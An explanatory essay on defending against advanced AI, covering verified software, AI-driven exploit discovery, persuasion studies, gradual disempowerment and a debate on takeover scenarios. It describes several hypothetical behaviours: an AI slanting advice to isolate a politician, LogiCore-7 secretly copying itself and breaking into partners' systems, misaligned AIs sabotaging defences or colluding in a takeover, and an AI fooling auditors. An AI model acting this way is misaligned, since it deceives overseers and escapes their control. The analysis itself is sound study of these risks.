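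Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project is more comparable to seL4. The two MIT researchers used AI agents to write the proofs for xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines. They verified it in 102 days and found 11 bugs. If both worked full time, that is about seven months of work for one person. They still had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They have not proved that xv6 will always keep working, or that one running program cannot leak data to another.

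Their proof has about 240 lines for each line of xv6, roughly ten times the ratio for seL4. The extra length doesn't make the proof less reliable, because nobody has to read it. At the same ratio, a system of 30 million lines would need about 7 billion lines of proof, forty times what Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. AI might well write that much, but the parts of a large program interact, so the difficulty could grow faster than the length.

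### Finding flaws and getting them fixed

Most software has no such proof, so its safety still depends on whether defenders or attackers find its flaws first. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to security researchers, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start. OpenAI has a similar programme named Daybreak.

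Anthropic also uses Claude to search widely used open-source software for security flaws. According to Anthropic (2026), outside security firms check what Claude finds and privately notify the software's maintainers, who then have time to write a fix before the details become public.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing updates by early November. The model also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system and wrote 948 working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to gain more control of a machine.

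A fix protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of this with GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The researchers gave it access to security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. If a user loaded a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer.

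Each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours, according to a Russian summary, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). The researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Google's Chrome browser and failed. Later models may succeed against Chrome, but the difference shows that some products are much harder to attack than others. In its 27 October release, Mozilla closed the gap that the attacks had relied on.

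Criminals are also trying to use AI to turn security fixes into attacks. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered an AI system designed to do this. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company GreyNoise tracked from the end of August. One person used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software with two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents started with an empty workspace and made their first real break-in within four hours. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

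Quick updates would have protected many of those schools, but sometimes even an immediate update comes too late. In October, details of two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, leaked early, and Amazon recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before a fix existed. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw from only a rough description. Open-source projects usually discuss a flaw in a small group before announcing it, which becomes risky if one careless remark is enough for an attacker to find it. Developers can at least deliver a fix at the same time as they publish it, which would have removed the attacker's opportunity in the Firefox experiment.

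### How long is the head start?

Early-access programmes help only until attackers have models as good as the restricted ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

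If Epoch's figure holds, anyone could download a model with GPT-6 Cyber's abilities by about May or June 2027. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and nobody can recall it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded from the shrinking gap that restricting the strongest models no longer achieves much. But restricting them still helps protect software such as browsers, which update themselves, because six months is long enough to find and repair many flaws. It helps less with equipment such as hospital scanners, which a hospital may not replace for ten years.

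The six months are also a head start over people who use open models, but defenders would have no such lead over a misaligned AI at the front of the field. If its developer failed to keep it inside the company's systems, other defenders would have to rely on what they had already fixed or proved, and on any help they could get from weaker models.

### When the mathematics is weaker than people thought

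Even a correct program can fail if it relies on weak cryptography. Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that computers apparently cannot solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that the problems in common use are that hard. Cryptographers trust them because many capable people have tried and failed to solve them.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that AI had changed this for some of the cryptography that protects the internet. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses that had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public.

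The American authorities, whom the companies had told first, were less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices they issued on 2 December. In its own notice, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint notice with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat.

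Checking code for bugs would never have revealed these weaknesses. Someone verifying a program that used the affected cryptography would probably have assumed the cryptography was secure, and the proof would still have passed. This supports the pessimists, who expect a superintelligence to find attacks that nobody has considered. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, which is also worrying because a third could do the same and tell nobody.

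But defenders already had a replacement. The US standards agency NIST had adopted post-quantum standards to resist future quantum computers. These use different mathematics and are not affected by the findings, so the preparation for quantum computers also helps against this threat. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to these standards several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers will take longer, and the change cannot protect old messages that somebody has already copied.

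No one has proved that the new standards are unbreakable, either. Designers can reduce the risk by encrypting data with two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also build systems that let engineers replace the cryptography without rebuilding the rest. Both companies support testing models for such abilities because early discovery gives defenders time, although some people use the same reasoning to justify building stronger models.

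### New systems

Buterin's end state looks most achievable for a new system with a narrow job. Its designers can keep the critical part small, prove the properties that matter and choose hardware they can check. A more intelligent attacker would then have to target something the proof doesn't cover, such as the staff, the hardware or the cryptography.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, which gives each program only the specific permissions it needs. A photo viewer, for example, could open the picture a user selected but not the user's email. If a verified kernel enforces the permissions, an attacker who takes over the viewer gains little, so the viewer doesn't have to be perfect.

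### Old systems that people cannot replace

The world has built a computer industry worth trillions of dollars on insecure foundations, and few owners want to rebuild from scratch. Peterson and colleagues propose growing secure systems inside the existing ones until the secure systems replace them, as personal computers gradually displaced mainframes. They compare this to building codes that require owners to strengthen a house against earthquakes when they next renovate it.

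Gradual replacement is less suited to AI than to earthquakes, because AI is becoming more capable every few months. If owners replaced 5 percent of old machines each year, three-quarters would still be in use after five years. Peterson and colleagues also doubt that a disaster would speed up replacement. They expect panicked organisations to spend more on familiar methods that don't work, because unfamiliar ones look too experimental for an emergency.

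Some old code is small enough to verify now. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and planning from the start how to get people to adopt the verified versions. If a machine can't be updated, its owner can disconnect it or put a small verified gateway in front of it that passes only the few kinds of message it needs. The gateway would block most outside commands, but a harmful message of a permitted kind could still get through. An attacker far more capable than people would probably still get into many old systems, so owners should also plan to limit the damage.

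### Critical infrastructure

Power grids contain many old systems, and a cyberattack can damage equipment as well as software. Peterson and colleagues, writing before today's AI models, judged that the American grid was already highly vulnerable. They cited an estimate from the insurance market Lloyd's that damage could reach $1 trillion, and thought repairs would take months or even years. They considered safer grid software their most urgent recommendation by far.

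The companies that make such software may have little reason to improve it. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* gives industrial control systems and the software used by small banks and hospitals as examples, and suggests that charitable donors pay experts to secure them.

Buterin's view that misunderstood intentions matter little for vital systems seems too optimistic. A grid operator sometimes has to cut off one district to save the others, so engineers cannot just specify that the power stays on. They could specify and prove a narrower property, such as that no single command can disconnect more than one district. Where the software remains insecure, spare transformers and staff who can run a substation by hand could shorten the blackout after a break-in from many months to a few days.

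## Can a society resist AI that persuades and gains trust instead of attacking?

Even a formally verified program carries out commands from anyone with the right permissions, so an AI that could persuade an administrator to grant it those permissions would not need to break in. It might not need the program at all if it could persuade a government minister to do what it wanted.

Persuasion rarely has an identifiable moment of attack. A firewall works by keeping intruders out, which doesn't help a minister who wants an AI's advice. If the AI gives 400 honest answers and then slants one, that answer arrives in the same way as the others, and the minister may never learn that it was slanted.

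An AI may persuade the people who should respond to it. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin treats this as a threat to all his other defences. Those defences fail if an AI controls information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defending, or if it convinces enough people that anyone who prepares defences is a criminal.

A detector for manipulation would need a definition of legitimate influence, and people don't agree on one. Advertisers, lobbyists and election campaigns legally try to change people's minds. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, points out that no clear line separates legitimate communication and advertising from propaganda. A rule against false statements would not be enough, because an AI can mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. Someone would have to judge which selections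 are fair, and a hostile AI would have good reason to influence that person first.

### A second AI on the user's side

Buterin wants a less uniform information system, in which no single network decides what most people see. He thinks the internet is already breaking up in this way and welcomes the change, though it is chaotic. An AI would then have to win over many separate communities instead of one large audience. That helps only if the communities are actually separate. A hundred news sites that use the same AI model to write their articles could still all be influenced through that model. Forethought also worries that people might retreat into bubbles where an AI filters everything they read, which would make it harder for them to agree on a response to anything.

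Buterin also wants people to have AIs that run on their own devices and are explicitly loyal to them. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, as an early example. He expects the persuader to be only slightly more capable than the personal AI. The weaker AI might still be good enough, since it would only have to detect that a quotation is false or that the other side has a better case than the user has heard, not win the argument. But a program can't check an argument for fairness line by line, the way it can check a formal proof.

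Buterin concedes that giving everyone such an AI would be very difficult within the few years of *AI 2027*'s timeline. As a fallback, he proposes equipping the people who make the most important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some employees of technology companies. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs. Equipping only this group would be a much smaller job, but it would leave out the voters who choose the politicians.

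Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain thinks it has. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, may have an AI that could compete with OpenBrain's, but DeepCent raced just as hard, so its AI is misaligned too. American leaders would not trust an analyst from DeepCent anyway, and Kokotajlo thinks they would be right. Academics or small companies might eventually learn to align a human-level AI, but by then OpenBrain's AIs could be hindering them with regulation and distractions. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario and predicted he would get stuck explaining who builds the personal analysts and when.

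In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, thought that being able to tell which AIs were aligned might matter more than being able to build an aligned AI.

Kokotajlo's objection is strong against a personal AI that has to be nearly as capable as the persuader, but weaker against simple tools. A program that checks whether a quotation appears in its supposed source doesn't need to be loyal. People could build and test it years before anyone builds a superintelligence, although tools this simple catch only simple lies.

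### How persuasive is AI now?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

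The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and tried again.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
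| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI won mainly by volume, writing 294 words per reply almost instantly while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims shifted opinions more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up. An official who accepted only short written advice might therefore remove much of the advantage AI has today, though a more capable AI might need fewer words.

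Most of the effect had worn off when 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to the AI model GPT-4o remained after one month.

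AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. In the paper's fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

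All these people had agreed to take part in a conversation, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers recruited 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was an opening in the conversation.

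The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote, the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent of votes and the hidden campaign about 1 percent, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

Hidden persuasion did badly partly because the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 percent of the group still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Being in the group raised the share of people who had a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect across the group, 0.034, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who had one, still a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.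 Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The same abilities can correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In an early trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the reduction was still present two months later. A rule that made all chatbots less persuasive would also remove this benefit.

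Super-persuasion would mean being able to make almost anyone believe or do almost anything, and these results fall far short of that. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various human persuaders. That is a large effect for a conversation of about 14 minutes, but the policies were ordinary ones, and none of the experiments tested whether an AI could talk a guard into opening a weapons store. The experiments also used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer the newest, so they can't show what a superintelligence could do.

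Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to affect election results much in the near future. He worries more that it will steadily erode trust in institutions, which a society would need to organise any defence.

### Trust without super-persuasion

An AI may not need extraordinary arguments to persuade people if they spend enough time with it. *Risks from AI persuasion* observes that friends and partners probably influence people far more than short messages from strangers do, and that personal attention has always been scarce. AI can provide that attention at low cost.

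*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, describes a hypothetical AI that wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about a bill, and the mistake cost $40 million. Now a think-tank report, a remark from the chief of staff and a flood of emails, which all trace back to the AI, suggest that the adviser is disloyal. When the politician asks for arguments against this conclusion, the AI gives the weakest ones available.

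Sources that rely on the same AI can all be wrong at once, just as layers of defence can share a flaw. That shared origin matters more than the quality of any one argument.

The experiment with the hidden campaign is only modestly reassuring about AI advisers to politicians. That chatbot had to wait for someone to mention the economy, but a politician asks an adviser directly about the decision at stake. The politician also loses something by ignoring advice that is usually good, while a user can easily switch to another chatbot.

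One commenter on the post objected that human advisers are often biased too, and that democracies have survived them. The commenter saw the danger as a "temptation to defer" to a very competent adviser, which is different from persuasion. The author replied that an AI would have far more reach than a human adviser, because it would also summarise documents and decide what its user sees.

The distinction affects which defences could work. People can learn to resist a sales pitch, but it is reasonable to rely on an adviser who has been right many times. Officials already rely on AI mistakenly, even when it isn't hostile. Another commenter pointed to British police who banned Israeli football fans from a match, partly because of an earlier visit that AI had invented. That error came to light because other people could check it. Forethought expects outside sources of truth to limit how distorted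 beliefs can become, but warns that AI may make those sources harder to reach.

### A takeover that breaks no law

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins the government's trust mostly through good advice and ordinary lobbying. Barten and Martin ask who could stop an AI that gained control without committing a crime. The police can act only after someone breaks a law, and only on their own territory. Armies do not normally act against their own country's citizens, or presumably against those citizens' AIs. A security service has more freedom, but it could cause an international conflict if it acted secretly abroad and another state found out.

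The AI's owner might not help either, because some owners would not see their AI as a threat and others might want it to take over, believing it would govern better. Parliaments could give the defenders wider powers, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules could become dangerous or make citizens' lives worse.

However, institutions other than police and armies can also act. Competition authorities can block a merger even if nobody has committed a crime, and a parliament can limit how much of a ministry's work depends on one supplier. These powers are most useful early, because an official who already relies on an AI to assess mergers is poorly placed to judge whether that AI's maker has become too powerful.

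### Losing influence without an enemy

People could also lose control without any AI seeking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of economic output and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent, so companies need both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse orders.

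If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. Workers would lose their income and their ability to strike, and governments would come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. AI may also produce more and more of the culture that shapes what people want.

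Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion.

Every AI in this story could do exactly what its user asked, so Buterin's loyal personal AIs would not prevent the outcome. They could speed it up by making delegation safer and more attractive for each individual.

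The decline might look like prosperity for a long time. As an invented example, suppose people direct 95 percent of an economy and AIs direct 5 percent. If the human part grows by 2 percent a year and the AI part by 30 percent, then after 20 years the human part has grown by almost half, but its share of the economy has fallen to about 13 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

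*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on AI from being powerless. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and the person in charge. Delegating to AI endangers humanity's future when people permanently lose the ability to make those changes.

The central question is whether people can keep such powers once nobody needs their work. Oil states offer mixed evidence. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are there first. Norway still needs its people as officials and soldiers, though, and no society has yet tried to do without human labour.

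### What could institutions do?

Warnings and training have the best experimental support of the proposed defences against persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice explaining that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their opinions by about 48 percent, without significantly reducing their general trust in AI. Telling people which side the AI would take made no clear difference.

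*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a more active lesson, in which people play an AI model going through training. With this lesson, the odds that an AI would persuade them were 42 percent lower. If an AI persuaded half of an untrained group, it would persuade about 37 percent of a trained one. Both studies measured resistance soon after the lesson. Someone who saw the same warning every day alongside advice that was usually right might soon ignore the warning.

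Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders would compare a chatbot's answers to the same questions over time. Even hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so audits could reveal a campaign aimed at millions of users. The audits would be much less likely to catch one slanted answer to one minister, and an AI that recognised the auditors could answer them honestly while misleading other users.

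Forethought proposes tools that highlight misleading rhetoric, trace a claim to its origin, and show how reliable a speaker has been. Its *Design Sketches* (2026) adds personal systems that prepare briefings or warn users before they do something they might regret. No trials show that these designs improve decisions. Forethought thinks basic versions of several could be built now, but expects resistance from platforms that make money by holding people's attention. It also acknowledges that similar systems could manipulate their users.

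Kulveit and colleagues propose countering gradual disempowerment by measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI accumulates, strengthening human control over important institutions, and finding ways to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. For example, they would track AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. Such figures could provide a warning while people still have the power to respond. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

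Some older safeguards work even if nobody recognises the manipulation. A government could require a waiting period before any irreversible decision, and make every grant of authority to an AI expire unless people renew it. The fading effects in the persuasion experiments offer some indirect support for waiting, but those participants did not keep taking advice from the same AI in the intervening months. A waiting period would protect a minister much better if someone who did not use that AI reviewed the decision before it took effect.

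## Does defence need an AI as capable as the attacker, and could such a defender be trusted?

Defences differ greatly in how much AI they need. An air filter needs none, while the proofs Claude wrote for 123 software libraries needed a model from 2026. A personal AI adviser that could recognise manipulation by a superintelligent persuader might have to be nearly as capable as the persuader, and its user would have to trust it.

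### Three levels of AI involvement

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) sorts defensive measures by whether they need no AI, an AI too weak to take over the world, or an AI strong enough to do so. The strongest kind of AI helps defenders only if it reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, because otherwise it could become an attacker itself.

The table applies this sorting to the dangers covered so far. The entries are judgements.

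| Danger | Defences that need no AI | What today's AI can add | What would need an aligned AI near the attacker's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Filters, lamps, masks | Spotting new sequences in sewage, helping to design vaccines | A treatment within days for a disease beyond human understanding |
| Computer intrusion | Disconnected machines, strict permissions | Finding flaws, writing proofs | Finding the subtlest flaws in old code that nobody has verified |
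| Persuasion | Waiting periods, second signatures | Checking quotations | Judging whether a superhuman argument is fair |
| Armed robots | Nets, closed buildings | Tracking drones | Building and commanding a rival force |

A weaker AI can sometimes guard against a stronger one. Barten and Martin imagine LogiCore-7, a logistics AI that passes every alignment test, then hides copies of itself in secondary computer systems and breaks into the control systems of its partners' warehouses. Separate monitoring programs notice odd encrypted traffic and more computing than its declared job requires, and people disconnect its servers. The monitors don't have to understand LogiCore-7's motives, because they only measure traffic and computing. A far more capable AI might keep both within the normal range.

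Buterin's case depends on the last column more than his list of lamps and filters suggests. Lamps need no AI, but in *My response to AI 2027* he expects the world's second-strongest AI to install them by 2030. He also thinks people in such a world would very likely have a wearable device that prints medicines and injects them whenever the wearer encounters a new infection or poison. He acknowledges that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets so far ahead that nobody else comes close. The later superintelligence arrives, the more filters people can install and the more software they can repair without its help.

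Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly superintelligence could help a rival company foil any particular attack, so his forecast of defeat requires that no such AI exists, or that it arrives too late or is too weak. Both sides therefore need to know whether anyone will have an aligned AI nearly as capable as the most advanced ones.

### Who would build the defences?

In the LessWrong discussion that Kokotajlo opened in July 2025, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected that Buterin had overlooked where the defences would come from. In *AI 2027*, AIs invent all the new technology, and the best AIs belong to a single coalition that wants people out of the way. These AIs could avoid inventing a sensor or medicine that would block their takeover, or could deliver a version that worked badly. Demski argued that Buterin's picture needs many more independent centres of power than the scenario has.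 Even hundreds of leading AI companies might not provide them, because all would train their AIs on similar data with similar methods.

Kokotajlo imagines the competition disappearing during 2028 as the leading companies and their AIs absorb their rivals, form partnerships with them or drive them out of business. The misaligned AIs that remain could run many well-publicized defensive projects and leave out only the ones that would stop a takeover.

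Tom Davidson thought people could catch an AI doing this. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for another 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. The employees could then train it to stop, which might even remove the misalignment. Davidson conceded that OpenBrain probably wouldn't do all this, and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

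The test can reveal only omissions that human experts notice. An AI could also list all their ideas and then do the work badly, as Demski feared. Bad work would be easier to detect in some products than in others. A commenter called Viliam imagined an AI that invents a deadly virus and then sells a filter that stops every virus except that one. An ordinary filter would be hard to rig this way because it stops particles by size, and anyone can test it with harmless dust. A vaccine could more easily have a hidden gap because it teaches the immune system to recognise particular molecules. People could therefore accept air filters from an AI they don't trust, but would have much less reason to accept its vaccines.

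Kokotajlo's main reply was political. He argued that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing a concentration of power, they would be developing better ways to govern companies and lobbying to make them compulsory. In his view they are not, yet few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus that they should. He expects the same difficulty at OpenBrain, where some employees would decide that the AI was evil, but too few to shut it down.

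Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the comparison understated a company's power over its own AI. A few non-profits could not change OpenAI's behaviour, he argued, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could, and a company's power over its AI is more like theirs. Kokotajlo agreed, provided the whole company distrusted the AI, but he had been picturing leaders who trust it and worry about China while a few junior employees have doubts. If the company ran Davidson's comparison routinely, nobody would have to win an argument about the AI's motives before testing it, though somebody would still have to act on a bad result.

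### Does a six-month lead decide the outcome?

Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, while Davidson thought the delay would matter little. A model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein helps to show when each of them would be right. One AI starts first and prepares an attack, which takes time A. A second AI starts after a lag, L, and prepares a defence, which takes time D. The attack comes at time A and the defence is ready at time L + D, so the attack succeeds if

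A < L + D.

The model assumes both AIs take equally long to become capable, so this period cancels out. The table sets the lag at six months, and the other times are invented for illustration.

| Defensive job | Time needed | Ready, with a six-month lag | Against an attack that takes 3 months | Against an attack that takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the most important software | 2 months | Month 8 | Too late | In time |
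| Build factories for defensive robots | 24 months | Month 30 | Too late | In time |
| Equip most buildings with filters and lamps | 48 months | Month 54 | Too late | Too late |

The six-month lag changes only one of the six results. If both AIs started together, the software repairs would be ready in time for the three-month attack. In general, a six-month lag matters only if the attack takes longer than the defence, but by less than six months.

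The length of the attack matters much more. Davidson assumed that a takeover would take years, because the attacker would also have to build things. The aligned AI has time to catch up if the attacker needs its own factories and robots. But if the attacker can do enough damage with existing laboratories, networks and weapons, any defence that takes longer than a few months to build would be ready too late. Nobody has measured how long either kind of attack would take.

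The table also covers only the case where defenders wait for the second AI before they start. If people began equipping buildings four years before the attacker started preparing, they would finish on the day it started, and they would not need a friendly AI.

Yudkowsky doubts that people prepare in this way. His complaint that no AI existed to protect people from chatbot-induced psychosis was aimed at those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead as long as progress is gradual. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. Computer security is a partial exception, because Project Glasswing and Daybreak gave defenders strong models before attackers could download equivalents. But those programmes depend on developers who want to help, and software companies already had staff to fix flaws, while no comparable workforce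 existed to protect people from their chatbots.

A six-month lag can also mean a small or large gap in strength, depending on how fast each side grows. If each side's robot production doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's output about 1.4 times the follower's. If production doubles every month, the leader's output is 64 times as large. Kokotajlo expects progress to be so fast that a six-month lag would be too long. The worst case in Buterin's 80,000 Hours interview is a sudden leap, such as a new algorithm or a hundredfold increase in computing power. Whoever made the leap first could use it to find the next improvements before anyone else, and competitors might be left far behind.

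Measurements of released models suggest that followers have stayed fairly close to the leaders so far. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the longer estimate may be more realistic. None of these estimates includes unreleased models.

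These figures also don't show whether the follower's AI is aligned. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the front even while AI was rapidly improving itself. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra alignment work to take more than three months. A company that started one month behind and took four more months to align its AI would be five months behind, so the most careful company might also be the least able to defend anyone.

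### Would misaligned AIs combine against people?

Secure networks would not protect a country from an army. Kokotajlo gave the example of France, which might have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still have to fight robots from factories in both the United States and China. Finnveden suggested that governments might want several companies to supply their military AI, so that no single system commanded every unit. But he saw a more basic problem in the possibility that all the AIs were misaligned, since they might then join forces to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

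Davidson asked why AIs would side with one another rather than with some group of people. A single AI could inform on all the rest. Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of three misaligned AIs might help people defeat the other two in return for 80 percent of all future resources, since a joint takeover would give it only a third.

Whether that offer is attractive depends on trust. Suppose the three AIs have a 90 percent chance of succeeding together, and failure leaves them with nothing. Each can then expect 30 percent of the resources. An offer of 80 percent is better only if the AI thinks there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that people will both win and keep their word.

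Davidson thought people would have an advantage here, because they have legal institutions they are committed to upholding. AIs that were lying and breaking the law to seize power would find it harder to believe one another's promises. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they win. Finnveden answered that the AIs wouldn't have to rely on promises if they arranged for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He also thought people would probably not offer enough. Even if credible offers of large shares would prevent a takeover, he put the chance that people would make them below 50 percent.

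A much smaller offer might satisfy an AI that gains little from wealth beyond a certain amount. Finnveden allowed that a large Bitcoin wallet might be enough for such an AI, but granting irrevocable legal rights would probably require a government. Thane Ruthenis, also writing in the discussion, rejected deals altogether. He thought people could neither verify nor enforce an agreement with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once they were no longer useful to it. If they asked it for tools to check its honesty, he expected it to design the tools to fool them.

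A plot among AIs should be harder to keep secret when more of them take part, but only if they behave independently. If each has a 20 percent chance of informing on the others, a plot among three stays secret 51 percent of the time, and a plot among ten only 11 percent. If similar training leads them all to make the same choice, the plot stays secret 80 percent of the time, however many take part.

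People would also have to recognise when an accusation was true. Finnveden thought that once AIs became capable enough, people could no longer tell which of them was misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. Davidson hoped for evidence that anyone could understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its company's computers. He accepted that a careful AI might choose only plans too complicated for an informer to explain.

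### Many parties that check one another

In 2017, Peterson and colleagues made a broader case for relying on many AIs. They regard civilisation as a superintelligence made up of people, companies, states and machines with different goals, which mostly deal with one another voluntarily. Companies and states can already do far more than any individual, and some constitutions have kept them in check for centuries. The founders of the United States divided power among parts of government that could obstruct one another, instead of searching for a perfect ruler. They accepted slower decisions in return for a lower risk of tyranny.

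For AI, this would mean that many parties deploy many AIs at about the same time, for different purposes, and each AI limits what the others can do. Peterson and colleagues prefer this to giving one supreme AI the right goal, which would require designers to settle what people really want, a question philosophers have disagreed about for thousands of years.

The proposal requires secure computers before the AIs arrive, because AIs can hold one another to rules only if none of them can hack the machines that enforce the rules. Such computers are expensive, and Peterson and colleagues observe that a software protection is very unlikely to spread if it costs even 3 percent more than insecure alternatives. A processor that people could check for hidden trapdoors would also be at least ten times slower than an ordinary one.

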